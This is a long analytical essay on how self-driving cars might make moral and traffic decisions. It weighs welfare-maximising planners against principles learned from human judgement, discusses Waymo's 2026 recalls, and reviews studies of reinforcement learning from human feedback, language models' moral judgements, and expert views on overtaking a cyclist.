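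The careful driver looks like the best model. A careful driver slows well below the limit beside parked cars that might hide a child, and may break a rule when obeying it would be dangerous. But an engineer must decide what counts as careful driving before choosing the recordings, just as the designers of Kim and colleagues' wheelchair had to decide which pedestrians were well behaved.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles designed to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This standard is higher than the average driver's, and British courts already use a similar one to decide whether a person's driving was careless. The Act also requires an acceptably low risk of traffic offences rather than perfect obedience to traffic law.

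The Act became law in May 2024, but the government still had to write the safety principles and detailed regulations. In June 2025 it asked for evidence on the principles. At that point it planned for pilot services to start in spring 2026 and the full system to come into force in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, carmakers do not yet need authorisation under the new standard.

The British standard compares levels of safety, so a car could meet it without driving much like a human. It also leaves open many choices in ordinary traffic. For example, two careful and competent drivers might disagree about whether saving a passenger five minutes justifies a tiny extra risk to a cyclist.

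Dent (2026), in *Waymo made a virtual human driver to improve its robotaxis*, reports that Waymo created a virtual driver called ReD to help its cars avoid accidents, and likened it to a "behavioral crash dummy". An earlier Waymo model represented a driver who is never impaired and is always watching the developing conflict. Few people manage that on every trip, so Waymo was comparing its cars with a better-than-average driver. Such a model can be used to estimate when an attentive person would brake, but not to decide how long that person ought to wait behind a cyclist.

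### How far Waymo's system is learned

Waymo's driving software is largely learned. According to the company's August 2026 account, it has replaced many specialised modules with a few large models, so that data "rather than brittle human priors" determine what is relevant. It uses models that combine vision and language for situations such as an officer giving hand signals at a crash scene. The separate layer that checks proposed paths also uses AI, including reinforcement learning. The software also uses detailed maps.

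Waymo now trains its system only partly on recordings of human drivers. The training also reflects the company's own standards, because Waymo decides what its Critic flags as undesirable driving. Waymo has not described the system as maximising everyone's welfare.

### Closed lanes and hand signals

On 19 November 2026, Waymo filed two recalls with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other junctions where a person directs traffic. Each covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

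Waymo had already recalled 3,871 vehicles in June over a similar freeway problem, which it described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In April, its cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix six times. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo said the software may have been "inappropriately prioritizing" the avoidance of other freeway hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. The company updated the software to recognise these zones better, give them higher priority and slow down near them. Its cars began returning to freeways on 25 June.

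The problem came back in the autumn, when Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November. The company updated the software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, but three days later three cars entered lanes closed off with cones, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in these 11 incidents.

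California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety" and banned it. Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide. The company was still working on a permanent remedy when it filed the recall, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

In another freeway incident, on 6 November, the California Highway Patrol held back traffic on Interstate 280 while officers cleared debris, a manoeuvre known as a traffic break. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes a Waymo car edging towards a gap near the patrol cars and hesitating. Officers blocked the gap, and the car went back to waiting with the other traffic.

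The recall over junctions concerned cars that might not stay stopped after an officer's hand signal. It followed a collision in which a Waymo car had obeyed an officer's directions before something temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, about two weeks before it filed the recall.

Waymo's cars had made a similar mistake with school buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), some stopped or began to stop for a bus with flashing red lights, then set off again before the lights went out or the stop arm folded back. Waymo updated the software in late 2025, but most of the violations happened after the update. In November 2026, NHTSA began investigating whether the fix had failed.

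### Were the cars too rigid?

In these incidents, a largely learned system failed to respond to a morally important change of circumstance. It is unclear whether an aggregate-welfare algorithm would have done better or worse, because Waymo's system is a mixture and nobody tested a pure version of either approach on the same roads.

Waymo's explanation for the spring incidents does not make clear whether the cars failed to recognise the construction zones or recognised them but gave priority to avoiding something else. If a car did not recognise the zone, better moral weights would not have helped, and a welfare-maximising planner with the same perception software would have made the same mistake. If it did recognise the zone, the fault was in how it ranked the hazards. That would be closer to what critics of welfare maximisation mean by rigidity, and it would have happened in a system that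 learned much of its driving from data.

The failures at junctions and school buses were different, because the cars stopped correctly but then moved too soon. A planner that plans afresh several times a second must retain an officer's instruction even after the officer is out of view. Waymo has not said publicly whether its car failed to do this. A strict rule to wait for permission would have prevented the premature start, but it could also strand the car if the officer walked away. More flexibility, in the ordinary sense, might have made the car less safe in this case.

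The incidents also don't show that Waymo's cars are less flexible than human drivers, since people enter closed lanes and misread hand signals too. A fair comparison would need the rate at which each makes these mistakes over the same distance on similar roads, and researchers can't work that out from a count of 11 incidents in 40 days. Waymo's figure of 82 per cent fewer injury-causing crashes doesn't cover incidents like these, none of which caused an injury.

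Hogan argues in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that these situations are hard for self-driving cars because driving involves social behaviour as well as rules. For example, drivers wave each other through junctions and move to the edge of their lane to signal that they want to merge. Nobody has written down all these customs, which is a good reason to learn from conduct. But recordings of ordinary driving will contain few traffic breaks. When Hogan first encountered one, the police cars swerving across the lanes confused him, but he slowed down and stayed behind them because he assumed that officers with their lights on did not want to be overtaken.

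## Whether learned principles hold in new cases

A car that learns its principles from people's judgements or conduct will meet situations for which it has no examples, because no survey or set of recordings covers every combination of road, weather and people. It therefore constantly has to generalise, which means applying a principle fitted to observed cases to cases that nobody observed.

### Three verdicts that fit two principles

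The same observed judgements or conduct can fit more than one principle. For example, drivers who wait behind a cyclist before a blind bend may be obeying the double yellow lines or avoiding a danger they cannot see. Recordings from that bend fit both explanations, but on a straight, empty road with the same lines, only drivers who were obeying the lines would still wait.

Crash dilemmas can have the same problem. One principle, "minimise casualties", has the car take whichever action kills the fewest people. Another, "do not redirect harm onto bystanders", forbids the car to steer at anyone who was not already in its path, and has it minimise deaths among the remaining actions. Suppose everybody agrees about the first three of these invented cases:

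| Case | Options | Minimise casualties | Do not redirect harm | People's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stay and kill one person in the road, or swerve and kill three on the pavement | Stay | Stay | Stay |
| 2 | Stay and kill two people in the road, or swerve onto an empty verge | Swerve | Swerve | Swerve |
| 3 | Carry on at speed and kill two people in the road, or brake and kill one of them | Brake | Brake | Brake |
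| 4 | Stay and kill three people in the road, or swerve and kill one on the pavement | Swerve | Stay | Unknown |

Suppose each death carries a penalty of a, and redirecting harm onto bystanders adds a penalty of b. In case 1, the penalty is a for staying and 3a + b for swerving, so the verdict is consistent with any b of zero or more. Cases 2 and 3 put no bystanders at risk, so they don't constrain b. In case 4, the penalty is 3a for staying and a + b for swerving, so the car should swerve only if b is less than 2a. The three verdicts are consistent with a b of zero, which amounts to minimising casualties, and with a b so large that the car would never redirect harm.

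Getting the same three verdicts from a million more people would not narrow this down. If people disagreed, a logit model could estimate b from the percentages who gave each verdict, but the estimate would depend on how the model converts scores into percentages. Asking about case 4 is more informative. If people said to swerve, though, that would show only that redirecting harm counts for less than two deaths, so they might still refuse to hit one bystander to save two people in the road.

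A car that has learned the wrong principle can still score well on new cases. If 95 out of 100 test cases resemble the first three, it will get 95 per cent right.

### The Ethical Decision Head

Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethical Decision Head*, trained software to make crash decisions from human preferences. The Ethical Decision Head takes over from a car's ordinary driving software when braking cannot prevent a collision, and it either maintains course, swerves left or swerves right. The team built it in five steps:

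1. They wrote 200 crash scenarios and described each with 40 numbers, such as the car's speed and how many pedestrians were in each direction. They used 160 scenarios for training and kept 40 for testing.
2. They labelled each scenario with the action that two moral theories would prescribe. The utilitarian label was the action with the fewest pedestrian casualties, and the Kantian label was always to maintain course.
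3. Two raters from a college population, neither with any training in these theories, compared pairs of simulated manoeuvres and chose the more ethically appropriate one.
4. A neural network, the reward model, learned to give higher scores to the manoeuvres the raters preferred, using the Bradley-Terry model familiar from the survey research.
5. A second network, the policy, learned by trial and error to choose actions with high rewards. The reward model's score had a weight of 0.7, and a fixed safety reward had a weight of 0.3.

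This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and developers also use it to train chatbots.

The Kantian version learned to maintain course every time. Since that was always the correct label, the result showed only that the training software worked. The utilitarian version matched its label in 17 of 40 test cases (42.5 per cent). When the team removed the human feedback and instead trained the policy on a reward from the simulated environment, accuracy peaked at 90.3 per cent.

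Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the raters rewarded self-sacrifice over minimising casualties, and that the system learned ethics "as humans live it". If they are right, using human feedback to teach a car a moral theory may teach it something else.

### What the software may have learned instead

The policy trained on human feedback never swerved left, although swerving left was the correct utilitarian action in 100 of the 200 scenarios. Software that always swerved left would have matched the utilitarian label about half the time. If the test cases had the same mix as the full set, 20 of them called for a left swerve, and the policy was right in 17 of the other 20. In that case, 20 of its 23 departures from utilitarianism would have been in cases that called for a left swerve.

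It is hard to think of a moral value that would produce this pattern. A preference for inaction could explain why the policy often maintained course, but not why it also swerved right. The left swerves may have differed from the right ones in some way that mattered to the raters, or the training may have failed in one direction. Reversing left and right in every scenario would help distinguish these explanations, because a policy that follows a moral principle should then reverse its choices too.

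Self-sacrifice does not explain the mismatch well either. The utilitarian label is based on pedestrian casualties, so a car that killed its own passenger to save pedestrians would match it. Mbrice and colleagues elsewhere describe utilitarianism as minimising total casualties. Under that definition, self-sacrifice would conflict with the label only if it killed more people than it saved.

Mbrice and colleagues also report that the reward model overfitted, learning accidental features of its training data. As training continued, the learned reward levelled off while utility, measured by the utilitarian standard, kept falling. They attribute this to "human preference noise", an explanation that conflicts with their claim that the behaviour is not an artefact of model failure. Utility would also fall if the reward model had correctly learned that the raters were not utilitarians. Testing the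 model on unseen preferences would show which happened, but the team reports no such test.

Mbrice and colleagues acknowledge that two raters are too few to distinguish a widespread human value from one person's quirk. They also do not report how often the raters themselves preferred the utilitarian action. Instead, they infer the raters' values from the behaviour of a policy that may have learned those values badly.

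The two accuracy figures may not be comparable. The 90.3 per cent figure is the highest point on a training curve, whereas 42.5 per cent is a test result at the end of training. No score on 40 test cases can equal 90.3 per cent, since 36 correct answers give 90 per cent and 37 give 92.5. The version with human feedback levelled off near 50 per cent on its own training curve. A fairer comparison would still show a gap of about 40 points, so removing the feedback clearly changed what the policy learned.

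But the gap does not show which policy is better, because a policy that had learned the raters' preferences perfectly would still lose marks whenever the raters disagreed with utilitarianism. Scoring it against new judgements from the same raters would test whether it had learned what they value. Whether a car should act on those values is a separate moral question, and agreement with a utilitarian label answers it only for people who already accept utilitarianism.

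### Omission bias

Mbrice and colleagues attribute the raters' preferences to omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by not acting. There is good evidence for this bias. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*, a meta-analysis of 21 samples, reports an average difference of 0.45 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.14 to 0.77). The effect was stronger for judgements of wrongness and blame than for decisions. Some tests also suggested that studies finding an effect were more likely to be published.

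A single choice to do nothing may reflect omission bias or a preference for the outcome. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, distinguish the two by asking about each dilemma twice. In one of their examples, a friend could kill a badly injured deer to end its suffering. In the first version, the friend is waiting for an instruction. In the second, the friend is about to kill the deer unless somebody objects. A person who declines to intervene both times lets the deer suffer in the first version and die quickly in the second, so they prefer inaction rather than either outcome.

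A researcher could do the same with case 4. One version would ask whether to make a car swerve away from three people towards one, and the other whether to prevent a car from swerving when it is already about to. Mbrice and colleagues did not use paired questions, so their results cannot show that omission bias had an effect. The Moral Machine's participants had only a slight preference for staying on course.

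Even the paired test does not show that preferring inaction is a mistake. Someone who believes that killing is worse than letting die could refuse to intervene in both versions on principle. The preference is a bias only if the difference between acting and not acting has no moral importance, which many deontologists deny.

The difference between an act and an omission is also less clear for a car than for a person. A driver who freezes may not have decided anything, but a planner scores staying in lane against other paths before selecting it. The designer chooses whether to treat that path as an omission. If raters judge a car's manoeuvres as they would a frightened driver's, their answers may reflect a distinction that doesn't apply to the software.

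### Language models as stand-ins for people

Developers cannot survey people about every new situation, but they could ask a language model what people would consider right. This would be useful only if the model's answers matched people's judgements in those situations.

Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 versions of language models on dilemmas like those in the Moral Machine. There were 10,000 scenarios, though models that reason at length before answering received only the first 5,000. For each model, Takemoto calculated nine preferences, such as how much more often it spared the young than the old, and measured their distance from the human averages:

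D = √ Σ (model's preference − human preference)², summed over the nine preferences

Larger models made judgements closer to people's. The distance fell in proportion to S^(−0.10), where S is the model's number of parameters (adjustable values). A tenfold increase in size therefore reduced the distance by about 21 per cent, and halving it would take about a 1,000-fold increase. Size explained half the variation between models. Models that reasoned at length also came closer to people's judgements, especially among the smaller models. Release date made no detectable difference after accounting for size. Takemoto had to use published estimates of size for commercial models.

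A model can be a short distance from human preferences overall and still differ from them in important ways. Suppose two models each match people on all but one preference. One exaggerates the preference for saving more lives by 0.4, and the other understates the preference for saving the young by 0.4. Both have a distance of 0.4, but they would choose differently when saving more lives meant sacrificing children. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2025), an earlier study of 52 models, found that GPT-4's preference for humans over pets was above 0.9, compared with about 0.6 for people. GPT-4 also slightly favoured overweight people, whereas the human participants favoured fit ones.

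A model closer to the human averages is not always better. Germany's rules would require a model to ignore age, sex, fitness and social status. A model that did this but otherwise matched the human averages exactly would have a distance of about 0.63, which it could reduce by favouring people of high status.

### Why matching an average does not show a shared principle

Suppose half of a population would always minimise casualties and the other half would never redirect harm onto bystanders. In case 4, 50 per cent of them would swerve. A language model that answers at random will match this average without following either principle, and it will disagree with everybody about half the time in cases 1 to 3.

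The Moral Machine's averages appear to combine different views. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) compared explaining answers by a single ranking of potential victims with explaining them by a mixture of rankings. The human data fitted a mixture equivalent to about 2.6 equally common rankings. Among language models, the equivalent number ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. GPT-OSS 20B's choices included a cycle that no single ranking can produce. It tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

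Averaging judgements can even create a principle that none of the separate sets of judgements follow. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, using 12 sets of questions unrelated to traffic. When the researchers averaged the answers across the sets, four of the models had orderly and similar rankings of moral values. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking did not match the ranking from any individual set. Reversing the order of the two options changed or disrupted the ranking in 26 of 30 comparisons.

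Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found similar instability with Moral Machine dilemmas. They put the same dilemmas to Llama 3.1 70B in 16 formats, changing details such as whether the options were called "Case 1" and "Case 2" or "(A)" and "(B)". Only 12.6 per cent of its answers stayed the same across all 16 formats. Llama was the most consistent of the four models they tested this way, all of which are now old.

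Oh and Demberg also found an imbalance in the scenarios from *The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024). In dilemmas about numbers, "Case 1" spared the larger group 75 per cent of the time. A model that always answered "Case 1" would therefore spare the larger group almost exactly as often as the Moral Machine's participants, whose figure was 75.5 per cent. Takemoto's 2026 paper refers to the earlier work for its method of generating scenarios and doesn't mention correcting the imbalance. Always giving the same answer would not by itself explain why larger models came closer to people, but it could distort the measured distances between models and people.

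Larger models also varied less in how far their judgements were from people's. Takemoto does not settle whether larger models are converging on shared values or only becoming more consistent.

Language models could also pass on their own biases. In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found that language models had a stronger omission bias than people. Most of the models also tended to answer "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. Comparisons of models before and after fine-tuning, the extra training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, suggested that it was the likely source of both biases. An engineer who used such a model in place of human raters might therefore give a car a stronger preference for inaction than the public has.

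### Testing on new kinds of situation

To test whether learned principles hold in new cases, researchers have to keep whole kinds of situation out of the training data. Gros and colleagues, whose models predicted 63.8 per cent of choices, do not seem to have done this. A harder test would be to train the models without any questions about, say, speeding in a residential area, and then check how well they predict the answers to those questions.

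Researchers can also change one morally important detail and leave the rest alone. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) did this in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* with 30 short descriptions of behaviour, which people and language models rated from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). People rated cutting off an elder's beard "to shame him" −2.9 on average. When the description ended "to shave him", their average rose to 0.5, but GPT-4o-mini's rating only went from −3.9 to −3.8. The correlation between people's and models' ratings was 0.97 or higher for the original descriptions, but only about 0.5 to 0.6 for the reworded ones.

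The four models in that study date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may detect such changes more reliably. The method is still useful for testing any system meant to predict moral judgement. In traffic, a researcher could check that a system's verdict on overtaking a cyclist depends, as it should, on whether the oncoming lane is empty and not on the colour of the bicycle.

Written tests can make it too easy to identify what matters morally in a case. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) criticises evaluations of language models for relying on prepackaged scenarios that highlight the morally relevant features. A car must work out from sensor data that, for example, a pedestrian is crossing legally. A system could therefore apply a principle perfectly to written descriptions and still fail on the road because it did not detect the relevant features.

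A pattern found in one story can also fail to hold in a similar one. In the first traffic experiment on the agent-deed-consequences model, the three components explained ratings of the yellow-light story far better than those of the pet story. Someone who had tested only the yellow-light story would have been too confident about applying its weights to other cases.

### Testing on new people

Data from one group may predict that group's moral judgements well and other groups' badly. Delphi, a language model trained to predict moral judgements, learned from 1.75 million of them, mostly from educated crowd workers in the United States, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Translating the questions is not enough to correct for this. *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024) reports that the same language model can have different preferences in Moral Machine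 dilemmas depending on the language of the question, and that its preferences sometimes differ greatly from those of humans.

A researcher could estimate weights from drivers in one country and use them to predict judgements in another. The researcher should compare these predictions with those from weights estimated from the second country's drivers, because people who disagree with one another are hard to predict with any weights. If the imported weights do much worse, the two populations may hold different principles, or they may hold the same principle but face different risks, as with pulling out of a side street. Showing both groups the same estimated risks would help separate disagreements about values from disagreements about facts.

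### Checking verdicts against reasons

People who reach the same verdict for different reasons may disagree about a new case, so researchers should also ask people why they reached it. In the simulator study by Lucifora and colleagues, most of those who chose to hit two road workers instead of a child thought the child was with its family. A car that learned only from their verdicts might hit two adults to spare any child, even one who was alone.

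*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) compared people's and AI models' verdicts and reasons on 500 moral questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched the human majority's verdict 88 to 89 per cent of the time. For questions about everyday right and wrong, the researchers also measured how far two respondents' reasons overlapped, dividing the number of reasons they shared by the number of distinct reasons they gave between them. Across these three models and four smaller ones, the average overlap between a model and a person was 0.35.

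Machidon and colleagues conclude that the same verdict can rest on different moral grounds. But the average overlap in reasons between two people was only 0.42, so people who agreed on a verdict often gave different reasons too. The models from the three leading companies had an overlap of 0.69 with one another, which suggests that they give a narrower set of reasons than people do. A car trained on the models' explanations might miss considerations that many people find important.

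Stated reasons may also be excuses that people, or language models, produce after reaching a verdict in some other way. Researchers can check this by using a stated reason to predict verdicts in new cases. Suppose someone refuses to swerve in case 4 because the person on the pavement "had nothing to do with it". If that reason explains the refusal, they should still refuse when there are five people in the road instead of three, but should accept swerving onto an empty pavement. If they swerve to save five, the reason was at best incomplete, and a car that followed it would act against their judgement.

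## Trade-offs, and methods that combine the two approaches

A welfare function can leave out something that matters, and a learned principle can fail outside the cases that produced it. In ordinary traffic, these weaknesses cause needless delays, close passes and surprised drivers far more often than deaths. The table compares the two approaches on six points. "Argued" means writers have given reasons that nobody has tested.

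| Point | Aggregate-welfare algorithm | Naturalistic approach | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unforeseen features | Responds if the feature changes a harm or benefit it predicts and counts | Responds if the feature resembles something in the data | Argued |
| Predictability for other road users | A small change in an estimate can reverse the choice | Closer to local habits if it learns from conduct | Missing |
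| Audit and responsibility | Investigators can repeat the sum | Easy with a short list of weights, hard with a neural network | Argued |
| Dependence on data | Needs data on risks and injuries | Needs these and data on judgement or conduct | Experimental for learned principles |
| Exposure to prejudice | Can shift harm onto people who are hard to injure | Can copy preferences about age, sex or status | Experimental for judgement data, otherwise argued |
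| Public acceptance | People approve of such cars but hesitate to buy them | Unknown | Experimental for crash dilemmas, missing for ordinary traffic |

Suppose a self-driving car comes up behind a horse and rider, which its designers never considered. A welfare function can handle this if the prediction software predicts that a close pass may make the horse bolt, because the function then counts the rider's likely injury. A network trained on drivers passing cyclists may treat the horse like a bicycle. If neither system predicts that the horse may bolt, both cars pass too close. *TrafficSignBench* (2026) makes a related argument about planners in general: handwritten rules are easy to interpret but work poorly in complex or unfamiliar situations, while learned planners are flexible but do not explicitly follow traffic rules. Nobody has tested both approaches on the same set of unfamiliar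 situations.

A welfare-maximising car can be hard for other drivers to predict because they can't see its estimates. If overtaking a cyclist is worth the risk only when it saves more than ten minutes, the car waits when its estimate is nine minutes and passes when it is eleven, though the two situations look identical to the driver behind. A car trained on local driving should surprise people less, at least where local drivers agree with one another. Soni and Fox measured how pedestrians responded to one vehicle's strategy, but no study compares how well people can predict the two kinds of car.

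Investigators can check both a welfare sum and a sum that uses survey weights, but for the second they must also ask why the respondents' answers should decide the matter. Neural networks are harder to audit. Gros, Kester and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing ethical challenges in automated vehicles*, argue that engineers may be unable to remove bad training examples without disrupting other learned behaviour, but that explicit models need someone to maintain the knowledge in them.

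An outside monitor can check a car's conduct without inspecting its planner. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports such a test on 20 systems at a Chinese competition. More than half failed to yield properly to road users with priority, such as emergency vehicles and pedestrians at marked crossings. The monitor detects the offence but not its cause, and investigators need to know the cause to assign responsibility.

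The experiments on data mostly concern principles learned from human judgement. For example, ethicists' average preference for obeying a traffic rule reversed when they watched a story instead of reading it. An aggregate-welfare algorithm avoids that problem, but if its designer guesses the moral weights, those guesses are not obviously better than a survey.

The evidence on prejudice comes from crash dilemmas, in which people favoured high-status victims. In ordinary traffic, prejudice could affect how much room a car leaves. If the recorded drivers passed shabbily dressed cyclists more closely, a car that imitated them might do the same, even if its code had no rule about clothes. A welfare-maximising car might pass a sturdy-looking cyclist more closely because the predicted injury was milder.

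The surveys about buying a car also concerned sacrificing passengers, so they do not show whether people would ride in a car that crossed double yellow lines to save them five minutes, or whether they would trust the car more if its weights came from the public.

### Meaningful human control

Suryana and colleagues treat such everyday decisions as a problem of meaningful human control. The term comes from debates about automated weapons, in which critics feared that nobody would be responsible for an unlawful killing. In 2018, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven developed the idea into a theory with two conditions. Tracking requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons for and against what it does. Tracing requires that some suitably informed person can be held responsible for its behaviour.

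A car could meet both conditions with nobody at the wheel, and a person may feel in control of a car that responds badly to human reasons. In the experiment in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), people using partial automation reported feeling more in control when they had continuous access to control through the steering wheel than when control passed back and forth between them and the car. This matters for partly automated cars, but a passenger in a driverless taxi does not steer. Gros and colleagues therefore emphasise control "before the loop", which people exercise when they design and govern the system.

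The tracking condition does not specify which reasons are relevant or how much each should count. Suryana and colleagues asked experts, so their answer is based on a kind of judgement data.

### What the experts said about the cyclist

Suryana and colleagues invited 35 specialists in automated driving, and 18 took part. Twelve came from universities and six from industry, and most worked in the Netherlands, the United States or Britain. Their fields included motion planning, human factors, ethics and law. The researchers first asked the participants what a car should consider when planning a manoeuvre. They then showed a video of the car behind the cyclist on the road with double yellow lines, and asked what would happen next and why.

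The answers to the opening questions contained 13 kinds of reason. Besides safety, legality, efficiency and comfort, they included fairness, emissions, local customs, public acceptance and communication with other road users. Two of the others, driver vigilance and warnings before a handover, matter only if a person must be ready to take over.

Experts who expected the car to stay behind mainly cited the law and safety. Only one expert, the specialist in law, said that it should stay behind. Those who thought it should overtake gave more varied reasons, saying that following for a long time could make the cyclist uncomfortable, frustrate the passenger, disrupt traffic and increase emissions. Safety was a reason on both sides, since one expert thought overtaking was risky and another thought disrupting traffic was.

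From these answers, the researchers inferred an order of priority:

1. Safety comes first.
2. Efficiency and comfort come second, along with public acceptance and interaction with other people.
3. Legality is conditional. Obeying the law is the default, but the car may depart from it when obedience conflicts with higher priorities and safety is "fully maintained".

This is weaker evidence for overtaking than it may seem. In the video questions, the researchers asked the experts for predictions and deliberately avoided prompting them to say what the car ought to do. Some volunteered an opinion anyway, and the researchers identified six who favoured overtaking and one who favoured following. During the interviews, they also asked the experts to rank the manoeuvres and the interests of the people involved, but left those answers for later work.

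The order also needs a numerical risk limit before a planner can use it. No manoeuvre is completely safe, and one of the experts pointed out that a car allowed to take no risk might never move. If safety had absolute priority, the slightest extra risk from overtaking would keep the car behind the bicycle indefinitely. Designers could instead set a maximum acceptable risk, as Geisslinger and colleagues did, and choose among the paths below it on efficiency and comfort.

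### A supervisor that scores human reasons

*A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* describes software that detects when a car's behaviour no longer fits the reasons of three parties: the policymaker, who wants drivers to obey the lane markings; the cyclist, who wants safety and comfort; and the driver, who wants to arrive soon. Each party has a score between 0 and 1, and the cyclist's score is the product of two parts.

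| Score | Equals 1 when | Otherwise equals |
|---|---|---|
| Policymaker | The car is on its own side of the road | exp(−0.2 × metres over the centre line) |
| Cyclist's safety | The car is more than 8 metres away | exp(−0.2 × (8 − distance in metres)) |
| Cyclist's comfort | The car is more than 8 metres away, or has been closer for under 5 seconds | exp(−0.2 × (seconds of close following − 5)) |
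| Driver | The car is more than 12 metres from the cyclist, or has been closer for under 10 seconds | exp(−0.2 × (seconds of close following − 10)) |

The original paper prints the cyclist's safety formula with the opposite sign, which would push the score above 1, so the version here follows the researchers' companion paper. The researchers took the distances and times from studies of cyclists and drivers. The 0.2 is an adjustable setting for how fast each score falls.

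The framework works in five steps:

1. The planner searches for a path, with a heavy penalty for entering areas that traffic rules prohibit.
2. A controller steers along the path and slows down if the car gets too close to the cyclist.
3. At each time step, the supervisor calculates the three scores.
4. If min(policymaker, cyclist, driver) < 0.7, it triggers replanning.
5. The planner can then temporarily reduce the penalty for prohibited areas, which makes a path through the oncoming lane available, and the controller follows the new path.

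In the simulation without the supervisor, the car stayed behind the cyclist, repeatedly slowing and speeding up, and reached its goal after 35 seconds. The policymaker's score remained at 1 while the driver's fell to almost zero. With the supervisor, the driver's score dropped below 0.7 after 11.5 seconds. The car replanned, crossed into the other lane, moved back and reached its goal after 18 seconds. The policymaker's and cyclist's scores dipped during the pass, and then all the scores returned to 1.

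An aggregate-welfare algorithm that counted the driver's delay might also have overtaken, so the simulation does not show that the car needed a separate model of human reasons. The scores also measure those reasons imperfectly. A car that stayed 13 metres behind the cyclist for the whole journey would score 1 for all three parties, however late its passenger was, because the driver's score falls only during close following. Overtaking ends the mismatch for the driver but creates one for the cyclist, whose safety score is about 0.27, far below the threshold, when the car passes 1.5 metres away.

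The researchers acknowledge that the supervisor detects conflicts between reasons but doesn't resolve them. In a companion paper, Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, go a step further and rank candidate paths:

score of a path = B × (w₁ × policymaker + w₂ × driver + w₃ × cyclist)

Each party's score is an average over the whole path, the weights add up to 1, and B is a factor that shrinks as the weights become less equal. The team compared staying behind the cyclist with overtaking at a small, medium or large distance. With equal weights, the closest pass scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. Small changes in the weights could change which option came out best.

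A preference for the closest pass is hard to reconcile with the experts' view that safety comes first. The formulas help to explain this preference. With an 8-metre threshold, passing at one metre gives a safety score of 0.25 and passing at two metres only 0.30, and averaging over the path further reduces the effect of a brief danger. The factor B cannot correct this, because it depends only on the weights and so multiplies every path's score by the same amount. It indicates when the weights are lopsided, but it doesn't change which path scores highest unless it is zero, in which case all the paths tie.

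Suryana and colleagues say that their method does not endorse breaking the law, and that the winning path conflicts with a public expectation that self-driving cars will strictly obey the law.

### Breaking a traffic rule for safety

Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021) argue in *Ethics of automated vehicles* that a self-driving car must sometimes break a traffic rule because obeying it would be more dangerous. The law already relies on human discretion, with phrases such as "due care", and the police overlook many minor offences. But a self-driving car records its own speed and position, so its records could provide evidence of every small breach.

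To find out when a breach might be acceptable, Reed and colleagues examined replies to a Law Commission of England and Wales consultation with 178 respondents, and informally asked experts they knew. They looked at two offences.

| Offence | When some respondents would allow it | Conditions they suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding | To finish overtaking before meeting oncoming traffic, or to slow down smoothly where the limit drops | A margin that depends on the location, for at most 5 or 10 seconds, and never just because a passenger asks |
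| Mounting the kerb | To avoid a collision, or to let an emergency vehicle pass | As a last resort, at low speed, with no danger to people on the pavement |

Respondents disagreed about whether self-driving cars should be allowed to speed or mount the kerb. Some said that any tolerance for speeding would become the real speed limit, and that a driver who has to speed to finish overtaking should not have started. Most respondents accepted mounting the kerb to avoid a collision, but only about a third accepted it to keep traffic moving.

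Reed and colleagues' main argument is narrower than the experts' view of the cyclist case, because it allows a car to break a rule only if doing so carries a lower overall risk of harm than obeying it. Saving a passenger five minutes would not be enough, but the car could cross the double yellow lines if staying behind the cyclist were more dangerous, perhaps because impatient drivers behind the car had begun to overtake the whole queue.

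The main objection is that people rely on cars to behave predictably. If other road users expect a self-driving car to stop at every red light, one that drives through to make way for an ambulance could cause a crash, and its manufacturer could be liable. As evidence that predictability matters, Reed and colleagues cite Goodall's finding that other vehicles hit automated cars from behind 4.8 times as often as they hit human-driven ones. But Goodall suggested that the cause was where and when the automated cars stopped, or stayed stopped, at junctions, which does not point to rule-breaking. A car can also surprise people by obeying a rule that most drivers bend.

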